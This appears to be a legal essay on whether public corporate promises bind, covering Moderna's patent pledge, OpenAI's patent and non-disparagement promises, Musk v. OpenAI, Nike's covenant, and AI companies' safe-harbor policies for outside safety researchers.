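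A presumption of reliance also has to deal with people who did not rely on the promise. Under securities law, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the share price, or that a particular investor would have bought anyway. If the same applied to pledges, Pfizer and BioNTech's concession would have defeated them. If the presumption could not be rebutted this way, courts would be enforcing public promises simply because companies had made them, regardless of reliance. That rule is defensible, but it would change the law more than a presumption would, and it would raise Chisum's concern in its sharpest form.

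Companies might also respond by making fewer pledges or attaching more disclaimers. Contreras would presumably reply that a pledge nobody can safely rely on isn't worth much anyway. That is a fair reply for patents, where manufacturers have to invest heavily years in advance. Disclaimers would also be a problem for the theory, because a court that presumes people relied on a pledge still has to ask whether their reliance was reasonable.

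Market reliance would help former employees less than it would help an industry. Someone who knew about the company's promise and spoke because of it can usually prove that directly. Someone who had never heard of the promise might benefit from a presumption of reliance, but it is not obvious why the law should protect them when they did not rely on it. The presumption would mainly help critics by protecting their privacy, because proving reliance may require them to give the company's lawyers their messages and drafts, including conversations with former colleagues who still work there.

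### Appeals and rulings in other countries

There is no known appeal against the pledge ruling. Pfizer and BioNTech appealed to the Court of Appeal only against Mr Justice Meade's decision on the patents, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Pfizer Ltd and others v ModernaTX* records. They lost in August 2025, according to Klos (2025), in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer*. The Supreme Court refused them permission to appeal further on 8 December 2025, and the UK Supreme Court's *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH and another v ModernaTX Inc and others* (2025) shows that this application also concerned whether a patent was valid. No higher court has therefore endorsed Mr Justice Richards's reasoning about the pledge. His judgment is a trial judge's decision, which other High Court judges would normally follow but an appeal court need not.

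On 5 March 2025 the regional court in Düsseldorf, Germany (Landgericht Düsseldorf) reached the same result and ruled for Moderna. Pfizer and BioNTech did not deny using the patent, and relied on the pledge up to May 2023. According to the court's press release, *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025), the judges held that Moderna had revoked its permission on 7 March 2022 through another press statement. They ordered the two companies to disclose their sales and profits and held them liable for damages. The ruling could still be appealed at the time.

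The German decision makes it harder to dismiss the English one as an unusual reading of boilerplate. In its press release, the court does not mention the forward-looking notice and explains only that Moderna gave permission and later ended it. But the press release is a short summary, so it does not show how the judges would have treated a company that had relied on the pledge.

As far as is known, American courts have not ruled on the pledge, and they may never need to. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* (2025) reports that, on the day of the Düsseldorf decision, the US patent office's appeal board found all the challenged claims in two of Moderna's vaccine patents unpatentable. If a patent is invalid, it doesn't matter whether its owner promised not to enforce it. The lack of an American ruling is unfortunate for former employees of OpenAI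 and Anthropic, since one would be a more useful guide to their position than an English judge's prediction of how an American court would rule.

### OpenAI's pledge to use its patents only defensively

OpenAI published its own patent pledge three months after the Moderna judgment, on 11 October 2024 according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). In the two-paragraph text of *Our approach to patents* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, OpenAI supports other people's work on AI models and pledges "to only use our patents defensively", provided the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

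OpenAI attached no notice about forward-looking statements and did not deny that it was making a promise. It used the words "pledge" and "commit", which are firmer than Moderna's "will not enforce". A company relying on OpenAI's pledge would be in a better position than Pfizer and BioNTech were on the point that most weakened the contract argument in London.

It would also have a better argument that OpenAI was asking for something in return. Moderna gained little directly when its competitors made vaccines, but OpenAI benefits when other companies refrain from suing it. A company that dropped a genuine claim against OpenAI because of the pledge could say that it had accepted an offer and given consideration. A company that never had a claim would be like the honest finder of the watch, and its failure to sue would not show that it had done either.

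OpenAI's patent pledge has no end date. A court could take that to mean the pledge lasts as long as the patents do, which would make it look more like a waiver than a temporary forbearance. Or it could decide that OpenAI left the duration open because it wanted to be able to end the pledge. In *OpenAI's patent pledge*, Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025) analysed the text in light of the Moderna judgment and saw its lack of a stated duration and its broad conditions as obstacles for anyone hoping to rely on it.

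The condition about harm is the most troublesome of these. MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that a company could trigger it by competing with OpenAI, or even by criticising it fairly and accurately. But if competition were enough, the pledge would protect almost nobody who might need it, and OpenAI wrote in the same paragraph that it supports other people's development of AI models. A judge who read the text as a reasonable reader would, therefore, probably require some more specific kind of harm. It is unclear what would qualify, and a company that misjudges this loses the protection entirely.

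MBHB went further and argued that a statement on a website is an aspiration, that it would not be a defence if OpenAI sued, and that OpenAI could change or cancel it at any time. The Moderna judgment supports only the last of these claims. Moderna's pledge was also a statement on a website, with a disclaimer attached, and it still gave Pfizer and BioNTech a defence under UK law for 17 months. By the same reasoning, a company that used one of OpenAI's UK patents and kept to the pledge's conditions would have OpenAI's consent until OpenAI withdrew it. A US court might require the company to show that it had relied on the pledge before allowing any defence. MBHB also warned that the pledge might not bind a buyer of OpenAI's patents, which is a good reason for anyone making a large investment to get a written licence.

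OpenAI had few patents to license at the time. MBHB found only 11 granted in the US, whereas Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone, and thought that OpenAI protected its models mainly by keeping them secret. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge*, noted that OpenAI could still sue under copyright, trade secret or contract law despite the pledge. Those rights matter far more to a former employee than patents do, because published criticism is unlikely to infringe a patent.

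## How firm the words must be: Nike's covenant, Sun's blog post and Musk v. OpenAI

Moderna attached a notice to its pledge denying that it had promised anything. Most companies are less explicit, so a court has to decide from the words and circumstances whether the company committed itself or was only expressing goodwill. Nike wrote a covenant broad enough to end a lawsuit. Sun Microsystems' chief executive congratulated Google on Android in a blog post, but Oracle sued Google over Android after buying Sun. When Elon Musk demanded a "firm commitment" from OpenAI's other founders, Sam Altman replied that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

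### Nike's covenant and the test it passed

In 2009 Nike sued a smaller company, Already, for copying the design of its Air Force 1 shoe. Already counterclaimed, asking the court to declare Nike's trademark invalid. Nike then gave Already a covenant not to sue, dropped its own claims and asked the court to dismiss the counterclaim too. Already wanted to continue with the counterclaim, partly because it feared that investors would stay away while Nike still had the trademark.

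American federal courts can decide only live disputes. But a party normally can't end a case just by stopping the conduct the other side complains of, because it could start again as soon as the case closed. The party has to show it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct "could not reasonably be expected to recur". In this case the conduct was Nike's enforcement of its trademark against Already.

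On 9 January 2013, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Already, LLC v. Nike, Inc.* that Nike had met this test. Snell & Wilmer's *Supreme Court Addresses Covenants Not To Sue In Already, LLC v. Nike* (2013) describes the covenant as unconditional and irrevocable. It protected Already, its distributors and its customers, and it covered Already's current and previous designs and any future "colorable imitations" of them.

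If Nike could have revoked the covenant, it could have sued again after the court dismissed the counterclaim. If the covenant had covered only existing shoes, Already would have risked another suit over its next model. If it had protected only Already, Nike could have stopped sales by suing the shops that carried Already's shoes.

Chief Justice Roberts could not think of a shoe that would infringe the trademark but fall outside the covenant. FindLaw's *Nike's Trademark Infringement Case Turns on Covenant Not to Sue* quotes him as writing that such a shoe, if it existed, sat "on a shelf between Dorothy's ruby slippers and Perseus' winged sandals". Already had not shown that it planned to make one. Roberts added that Nike would struggle to claim later that such a shoe existed, because it had told the Court there was no prospect of one.

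A promise not to enforce a non-disparagement clause, if it were as complete as Nike's covenant, would cover past and future criticism and protect publishers and broadcasters as well as the former employee. If a company promises only not to sue the employee, the employee still has a duty of silence, and the company might claim that a publisher induced the employee to breach it. Releasing the employee from that duty removes the risk for later statements.

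Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Holds Covenant Not to Sue Moots Counterclaim for Invalidity* warns that the ruling may encourage companies to sue over doubtful trademarks, knowing they can escape a challenge by giving a covenant. Four justices joined a concurring opinion that urged courts to be sceptical when a company uses a covenant this way.

### Assurances that were weaker than Nike's

The government failed the same test in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, sued over his placement on the No Fly List, and the government later took him off it. An official declared that the government would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court held unanimously that the case was still live, because the government had not ruled out relisting him if he did similar things in future. A company that says it has "no current plans" to enforce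 a clause likewise hasn't ruled out enforcing it later.

The company carries this heavy burden only if it makes its promise after somebody has sued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained this in Musk's case against OpenAI, in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Musk had complained that a director and an observer on OpenAI's board both had ties to Microsoft. Both had left before he added this claim to his lawsuit, so he had to show that the arrangement was likely to resume, and he had no evidence of that. A former employee who sued OpenAI today to have its non-disparagement clause declared invalid would face the same problem, because OpenAI made its promises in 2024.

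*SanDisk Corp. v. STMicroelectronics, Inc.* (2007) suggests how the employee might overcome it. ST's experts spent hours telling SanDisk how its products infringed ST's patents. ST's vice-president for licensing then said that ST had "absolutely no plan whatsoever to sue SanDisk". SanDisk went to court, asking for a ruling that it did not infringe. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court for patents revived it because ST's conduct showed that it was prepared to enforce its patents despite the vice-president's statement. A former employee could similarly point to a warning letter from the company's lawyers, or to legal action against a colleague.

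A loose assurance can also become binding if a company uses it to win a case. In *Organic Seed Growers v. Monsanto* (2013), farmers and seed companies feared that Monsanto would sue them if its patented crops contaminated theirs. Monsanto refused to sign a covenant, but pointed to a statement on its website that it would not enforce its patents over traces that reached a farm by accident. Its lawyers repeated this in court. The same appeals court dismissed the growers' case and held Monsanto to its assurance for traces of up to about one per cent. It relied on judicial estoppel, which stops a party that has won by taking one position from later taking the opposite one.

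A former employee could use the Monsanto ruling to get a firmer promise. The employee would ask a federal court to declare the clause unenforceable. If the company got the case dismissed by arguing that its public promise had removed any threat of enforcement, it would find it very hard to enforce the clause later. But OpenAI's exit agreement requires private arbitration for most disputes, so its former employees might not get far enough in court to try this.

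None of these cases was about an employment restriction, and none decided when a promise becomes a contract. The parties in Nike's case argued over what the covenant covered and whether it ended the dispute, so the Supreme Court did not need to ask whether Already had given consideration for it. A weaker covenant would also have left Nike's trademark open to challenge, which gave Nike a strong reason to make it binding that a company simply announcing good news to its former employees does not have.

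A promise can be useful without passing Nike's test. The test is whether the company might enforce its right in the future, so a promise it can withdraw will usually fail. A former employee who has already published a criticism needs much less, because even a waiver the company later withdraws protects what the employee said before the withdrawal.

### Sun's congratulations to Google

In November 2007 Google announced Android, a phone operating system that used parts of Java, the programming language Sun Microsystems had created. Sun's chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz, congratulated Google on his blog. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google that year for infringing its copyrights and patents. Google argued that Sun had applauded Android in public and in private for years. Oracle had deleted Schwartz's post by then, according to OSnews' *Sun CEO Explicitly Endorsed Android's Use of Java*.

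By the end of May 2012, Google had won at trial on other grounds. The jury had found no patent infringement, and Judge William Alsup had ruled that copyright did not protect the structure of the Java packages in dispute. Because Oracle was likely to appeal, *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law on Equitable Defenses* (Alsup, 2012) also addressed two of the defences that Google had based on Sun's friendliness.

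Google's first defence was that Sun had given it an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from how the parties behaved. Alsup found that Sun had never affirmatively given permission, and that congratulations were not enough. He also could not have worked out what such a licence covered, because Sun had praised Android as a whole, and Google's theory would have excused any infringement in it. The two companies had negotiated for a real licence and failed to agree, and Alsup thought it would be "most bizarre" to find an implied one after that.

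Google's other defence was waiver. Alsup required an "overt act" showing that Sun intended to abandon its rights. Google's best evidence was Schwartz's testimony that Sun had decided not to sue over Android. Alsup held that this decision was not an overt act, and that Sun was free to change its mind as long as the decision had not induced Google to rely on it. The congratulations were public, but they did not clearly indicate that Sun was giving up any rights. Google also conceded that Oracle still asserted its rights in other parts of Java, so it had to show that Sun had abandoned the particular rights at issue.

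Alsup was applying federal copyright and patent law, but his reasoning carries over fairly well to a contract clause, since California also requires a party to give up its right intentionally. A former employee gains little from discovering internal emails that show the company's managers decided years ago not to enforce the clause. A chief executive's post that the company admires people who speak up would not be enough either. Sam McCandlish's comment that Anthropic would "welcome that feedback" is, on its own, about as weak as Schwartz's post. But McCandlish also named the non-disparagement agreement and said that Anthropic would not enforce it over safety concerns, which is much closer to an overt act than anything Sun did.

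Alsup did not decide Google's estoppel defence, because Google no longer needed it. Estoppel was the better argument for a company that had built a product with Sun's encouragement. In advisory answers, the jury had found that Sun's conduct would reasonably have led Google to believe it needed no licence, but that Google had not shown it relied on that conduct. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, said that Google could still raise estoppel when the case returned for a second trial in 2016. It predicted that Oracle would reply that Sun did not know at first what Google had copied. No court decided the estoppel defence, and in 2021 the US Supreme Court ended the case by ruling that Google's copying was fair use.

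### Musk's demand for a firm commitment

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing among other things that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had promised him that OpenAI would remain a non-profit and make its technology open source. He had no signed contract and no document setting conditions on his gifts, so he relied heavily on emails.

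On 20 September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay" a non-profit. Altman answered the next day: "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he would "like to continue" with it, but neither man wrote that he was committed.

Brockman's private notes suggest he knew the difference. That November, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if OpenAI became a b-corp, a kind of for-profit company, three months later, "then it was a lie".

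Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled several times on the legal effect of these exchanges. In March 2025, when Musk asked her to block OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, she called it "debatable" whether his emails and posts created a contract or a charitable trust (a gift that the recipient must use for a particular purpose). She found the emails "highly suggestive" but called the question a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. Part of the difficulty was evidence that Musk had himself considered making OpenAI a for-profit.

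Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, held that the emails were not an express contract, meaning one stated in words. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. She also let his fraud claim proceed, because the statements he complained of were too specific to be "puffery".

The same order contains the ruling closest to the position of someone relying on a public announcement. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it wrote on its website that it aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk claimed that this was false advertising. The judge dismissed the claim because Musk had not relied on the statement. By his own account he had agreed to fund OpenAI six months earlier, and he had helped to write the statement. The claim was under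 an advertising statute rather than contract law, but promissory estoppel also requires reliance, so Musk would have had the same difficulty there.

Musk's contract theory never reached a verdict. The judge had ordered him to choose between overlapping claims, and in October 2025 he dropped the implied contract in favour of unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that the other side has no right to keep. In January 2026 she sent the fraud, charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims to trial, and her reasoning on fraud could help a former employee. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be fraud. If a company announced that it would not enforce its clauses while its managers planned to use them, someone who suffered a loss by relying on the announcement could sue for fraud even if the promise was not a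 contract. Proving the fraud would probably take documents as candid as Brockman's.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) adds that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and never reached the allegations. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of late 2026, there is no known ruling on an appeal. The case is therefore not authority on whether OpenAI's founding statements were binding.

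Time limits would be less of a problem for a former employee than they were for Musk. He was suing OpenAI, and he had to file his fraud claim within three years of when he discovered the fraud or should have discovered it. A former employee would more often be the one sued, and would use the company's promise as a defence. In *Styne v. Stevens* (2001), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a person can generally raise a defence at any time, even if it is too late to bring a claim on the same ground.

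### A mission and a clause

Even if Musk wins on appeal, a ruling on OpenAI's mission would have fairly little bearing on its non-disparagement clauses. A promise to pursue a mission leaves the company to decide how. OpenAI's founding certificate stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about when that is. A mission may also take decades, and circumstances change in that time. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Judges are reluctant to treat mission statements like this as contracts, because they would then have to supervise how the company runs its business.

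A promise not to enforce a clause is narrower, because it concerns one term of one document. The company keeps it by doing nothing, so it does not need to raise capital or beat a competitor. A breach is easy to recognize because it takes the form of a lawsuit or a demand for money. A court can give effect to the promise by refusing to enforce the clause, without ordering the company to do anything.

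The promise made to former employees is clearer than the one Musk alleged, but most of them would have more trouble than Musk explaining why it binds. He had paid OpenAI millions of dollars, so if its founders did promise him something, he could point to that money as consideration. People who left a company before its announcement usually have no consideration to point to.

### From "we do not intend to enforce" to "we irrevocably release"

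Suppose an authorised officer of a company emails one of the sentences below to a former employee whose contract is under California law. The employee has given nothing in return, and the email contains no disclaimer.

| Sentence | What it would probably achieve | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not intend to enforce your non-disparagement clause." | Little for certain; perhaps a waiver until the company changes its mind | It describes a plan, though a personal email suggests something more |
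| "Our policy is not to enforce these clauses." | A slightly better argument for waiver while the policy lasts | A policy is more settled than an intention, but companies revise policies |
| "We will not enforce your clause." | Protection for criticism made before the company withdraws the promise | It is a promise about a named right, but it leaves the duty in place |
| "We will never enforce your clause, and you may rely on this when deciding what to publish." | The same, with a much stronger case for promissory estoppel | The company has invited reliance, so it can hardly call reliance unreasonable |
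| "We permanently waive your clause." | Protection for past criticism, and probably for future criticism | A court could treat it as a release, because "permanently" leaves the company nothing to enforce |
| "We covenant never to sue you for breach of your clause." | Permanent protection from lawsuits, if there is consideration | A contract never to sue discharges the duty, but a bare promise may not |
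| "We release you from your clause." | The end of the duty | A written release needs no consideration in California |
| "We irrevocably release you from your clause and from any duty to keep it secret." | The end of both duties, with the least room for argument | It leaves no doubt that the change is final, and it covers secrecy |

The first sentence is close to the wording some former OpenAI employees received. Adding "currently" would make it even weaker, for the same reason the government lost in *Fikre*. Adding "against anyone" would extend it to more people without making it firmer.

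Someone about to publish gains the most when the wording reaches "will not", because the company is then making a promise and not just describing itself, while someone who wants to speak freely for years gains the most from "release". For wording between the two, the result depends more on what the employee did than on the company's choice of verb. Someone who turned down a job to write a book after reading the fourth sentence might have nearly as much protection for that book as a release would give. Someone who read the same email and did nothing could lose its protection once the company gave reasonable notice.

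"We permanently waive" is the hardest sentence to classify. Under the New York rule in *Nassau Trust*, a company might still be able to withdraw a waiver for the future even if it called the waiver permanent. But California's section 1541 does not require a written release to contain the word "release", so an employee would have a good argument that a company extinguishes a right by giving it up permanently, in writing, to a named person. An express release would be safer.

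A covenant can protect an employee less than a release does, even though it sounds more formal. If the employee gives nothing for it, the company can argue that it was never a contract. Section 1614 of California's Civil Code helps the employee a little by treating a written instrument as presumptive evidence of consideration, and section 1615 requires the company to prove that there was none. But the company could probably prove that easily if it had sent the email unprompted. The sample covenant also rules out only lawsuits, not other remedies such as taking back equity.

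The word "irrevocably" adds little to a release, which is final without it, though it helps against a company that later claims it meant only a temporary waiver. It does not make a promise binding without consideration or reliance, because it only stops a company from withdrawing a commitment that already binds it. The word was useful in Nike's covenant because the rest of the document was already firm. An employee who can ask for only one change to the company's draft would do better to ask for "release" in place of "will not enforce" than to ask for "irrevocably".

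## AI companies' promises not to act against outside safety researchers

Outside researchers who test AI models also depend on published promises, but they usually read the promise before doing anything that could get them sued. In some ways this makes their legal position stronger than a former employee's. However, many of these promises don't cover research into how a model behaves.

### How terms of service get in the way of safety research

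To use most leading models, a person has to open an account and accept the company's terms of service. These terms usually forbid trying to bypass a model's safeguards or produce harmful output, but a researcher may have to do this to show that the safeguards fail. The company can respond by closing the account or suing for breach of contract.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or reason when it repeatedly suspended an artist who found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars and interrupt any other work that needs the same account.

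Two American statutes add to researchers' legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It is uncertain how far either statute applies to testing a model, but OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, when it tried to have the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit dismissed and alleged that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

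### The 2024 proposal

Software companies had already given people who look for security flaws partial protection through safe harbors, which are published promises not to act against good-faith research that follows stated rules. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, pays people for reporting flaws through its bug bounty program. Mozilla (2018) promised not to sue participants under any law or its own terms of service, and declared their research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

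By early 2024 several AI companies had safe harbors, but these mostly covered research on traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. They usually did not protect a researcher who showed that a model produced hate speech or dangerous instructions. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies extend their protection to research on any behaviour their usage policies forbid, and divided the proposed protection into two commitments.

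Under a legal safe harbor, the company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against researchers who follow its rules. It would also treat their work as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service for that purpose. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, let anyone it suspended appeal, and reinstate wrongly suspended accounts. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

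Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this left companies free to stifle research they disliked, and also proposed that researchers be able to justify their conduct in court afterwards.

An open letter supporting the safe harbor proposal attracted more than 350 signatures, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OpenAI had already responded to a draft of the proposal in January 2024 by widening its own safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research", although the scope remained somewhat unclear. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, published in June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who had co-written the proposal, asked Congress to act as well.

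### What companies have adopted

AI companies have been uneven in adopting safe harbors for outside researchers. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among companies whose disclosure policies mentioned AI, 67 per cent included a safe harbor, compared with 18 per cent of those whose policies did not. The researchers identified these clauses mainly by their headings, so they may have missed promises elsewhere in the documents.

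A company can offer a safe harbor without welcoming research on its models' behaviour. Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), but only three accepted jailbreak reports as eligible.

The most complete standard wording so far comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies and announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* authorises good-faith AI research, exempts it from conflicting terms of service, and promises not to sue or report the researcher. The statement covers any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough for most safety research. It binds only companies that adopt it. The bounty policy that Anthropic published on HackerOne's platform in May 2026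 does not contain this wording.

The main developers' policies differ a good deal in what they give the researcher.

| Policy | Authorises the research | Waives conflicting terms | Promises not to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's standard statement (2026) | Yes | Yes, "on a limited basis" | Yes |
| Anthropic's disclosure and bounty policies (2025 and 2026) | Not expressly | No | Yes, if Anthropic decides the researcher acted in good faith |
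| OpenAI's bounty programs | Probably, within their rules | Probably, within their rules | It has a safe harbor, which it denies to people who use threats |
| Google's general bounty rules (February 2025) | By implication | No | No |
| Cohere's usage policy (early 2024) | Yes, it calls adversarial testing "allowable" | In effect, for that testing | No express promise |

OpenAI is the hardest to classify. On its disclosure page, it says it values "hackers acting in good faith" but makes no legal promise, and it leaves the details to the bounty rules. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the original rules denied safe harbor to anyone who used extortion or threats. According to BestHub's *OpenAI Launches $20K Bug Bounty*, a secondary account, those rules also authorised testing within their scope and took priority over conflicting agreements. OpenAI has changed its safe harbor since then, so that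 summary may be out of date.

OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety and abuse risks on 25 March, separate from its security program. SecurityWeek reported that the new bounty follows the security program's rules, with several additions. General jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programs on particular harms and invites researchers to apply. Google's October 2025 AI bounty also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

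### Permission compared with a promise not to sue

A company that promises only not to sue has not necessarily permitted the research, as the judge in the Moderna case recognised. Researchers may still have breached the terms of service, and the company can still close their account.

Authorisation protects the researcher better than a promise not to sue, because the researcher does not need to show consideration or reliance. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the company has to prove that the researcher had no authorisation or exceeded it, so permission defeats the claim at the outset. Permission helps in the same way under section 1201, which defines circumvention as something done without the copyright owner's authority. Neither statute deals with the terms of service, so the company also needs to waive any terms that forbid the testing.

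Google's rules contain no safe harbor, but they probably authorise some testing. Google invites people to look for flaws in its services and warns that it "can't authorize" tests of its partners' systems, which suggests that it does authorise tests of its own. But under the rules, testing also "must not violate any law", a condition that does little to help a researcher work out whether a test is legal.

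In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises that it "will not pursue any legal action" over research that follows the policy, which is clearer than anything in Google's rules. But the promise applies only if the researcher made a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Anthropic generally presumes good faith when people follow its guidelines, and a court might limit its discretion further. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development California* (1992), the Supreme Court of California held that a party with discretion under a contract must use it in good faith. That rule applies only if the policy has become a contract. If the researcher has to rely on promissory estoppel instead, Anthropic can argue that its promise is not clear because it may decline to apply it.

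A larger problem is that Anthropic's policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic does invite reports of jailbreaks by email, with enough detail to reproduce them. A researcher could argue that a company which asks for such reports must permit the work needed to write them. This argument is better than Google's, which relied on Sun's congratulations, because Anthropic is asking for something specific. Inferring permission from an email address is still risky when the same policy expressly excludes the testing. Anthropic also runs a bounty program for the classifiers that help it detect misuse, and participants should look for protection in that program's own terms.

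Conditions can weaken even a firmer safe harbor. IBM (2025) defines good-faith research as work designed to avoid harm to "individuals, the public, and IBM". The US Justice Department's similar definition mentions individuals and the public but not the company. An embarrassing discovery could harm IBM's reputation, but a judge would probably apply the condition only to harm to its systems or business operations, since any report of a serious flaw is embarrassing. *Safe Harbor*, a clause that the disclose.io project offers for companies to copy, is more forgiving because the company agrees not to take legal action over "accidental, good-faith violations" of its policy.

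### Why researchers can prove reliance more easily

No court is known to have ruled on an AI company's safe harbor, so a researcher would have to rely on general law. But researchers can usually produce evidence that former employees lack, because they read the policy, choose a system it covers, and follow its instructions. Anthropic requires participants in its bounty program to register accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to their requests. Its own records would therefore show who was testing under the policy and when they started.

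Researchers also change what they do because of the policy. Without it, someone who would have tested the model anyway might not have stopped at the first sign of private data or waited for the company's permission before publishing. Accepting those limits is a form of reliance, which Pfizer and BioNTech could not show.

The case for a contract is also stronger when a company runs a bounty program, because the company asks for reports and benefits from them, as the smoke-ball company benefited from people using its product. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, anyone who submits a report gives the company full rights to use the report's contents to fix the problem. Even a researcher who receives no reward has given Anthropic something it wanted, so a court could find a unilateral contract. Google's rules come close to describing a bargain, since the company pledges to fix bugs promptly and asks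 for advance notice "in exchange", but that pledge is not about lawsuits.

Researchers lose this advantage when their work falls outside the policy. Someone who reads that a company's safe harbor excludes adversarial testing and then does such testing anyway can hardly claim to have relied on the safe harbor.

### When the policy ends during the research

Suppose a Californian company has adopted HackerOne's wording. A researcher reads it on 1 March and starts testing the company's model. The researcher reports a flaw on 20 March and by the end of the month has found another but not finished writing it up. On 1 April the company replaces the policy with a notice that the program has closed. The researcher doesn't see the notice and keeps testing. On 10 April the company emails the researcher to say it no longer permits the work, but the researcher continues for another ten days.

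The researcher is protected for the flaw reported on 20 March because they found and reported it while the company's permission was in force, and closing the program cannot make that access unauthorised in hindsight. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, flaws disclosed before an update "will remain subject to the policy then in effect". Anthropic's older disclosure policy is less clear because it refers to "the then-current policy in effect", which someone could misread as the new policy. When Anthropic closed one of its reporting programs on HackerOne, it said it would keep processing the reports it had already received.

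The unfinished report is less clearly protected, even though all the testing took place before 1 April. HackerOne's statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active", so on a literal reading the researcher missed the deadline. Anthropic's rule also depends on when the researcher discloses the flaw. The researcher would have a strong argument from promissory estoppel, because they relied on the promise when they did the testing and could not have known that the program was about to close. A judge would probably not let the company turn permitted research into a breach by closing the program without warning. A company could avoid this uncertainty by accepting reports for, say, 30 days after closure.

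The legal position on the testing between 1 and 10 April depends on whether the website notice was enough. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a customer did not have to keep checking a company's website for changes to their contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also generally requires intentional access without authorisation, which is hard to prove against someone who reasonably believed they still had permission. The researcher's position would be weaker under a policy like Anthropic's, which includes a warning that the company may change it at any time by publishing a new version. A careful researcher would check the page each day before testing and keep a dated copy. If an English court followed the Moderna ruling, it might allow no grace period.

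After the email of 10 April, the researcher has little protection. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. The court also held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. An email that announced only the end of a bounty might therefore leave the researcher free to use the model as an ordinary customer, but the terms of service would again forbid the testing. The researcher could ask for time to finish work that would otherwise be wasted. A court might allow a few days to secure the data and complete a report, but is unlikely to allow new tests.

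### Prosecutors, third parties and closed accounts

A company can give up its own claims, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne meant its AI safe harbor to build on that policy. But the department can change its policy, and state prosecutors do not have to follow it. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover research into a model's bias or harmful advice. Some material is illegal to generate for any purpose, and Longpre and colleagues thought that protecting research that generates it might require legislation. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the OECD and the European Union are promoting immunity for researchers who work within authorised disclosure schemes.

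A company's authorisation is still useful in a criminal case as evidence that the access was lawful. HackerOne's promise not to report researchers also makes an investigation less likely. Anthropic does not promise this, and its safe harbor is subject to the company's "applicable laws and legal obligations", so it could still hand over records under a court order.

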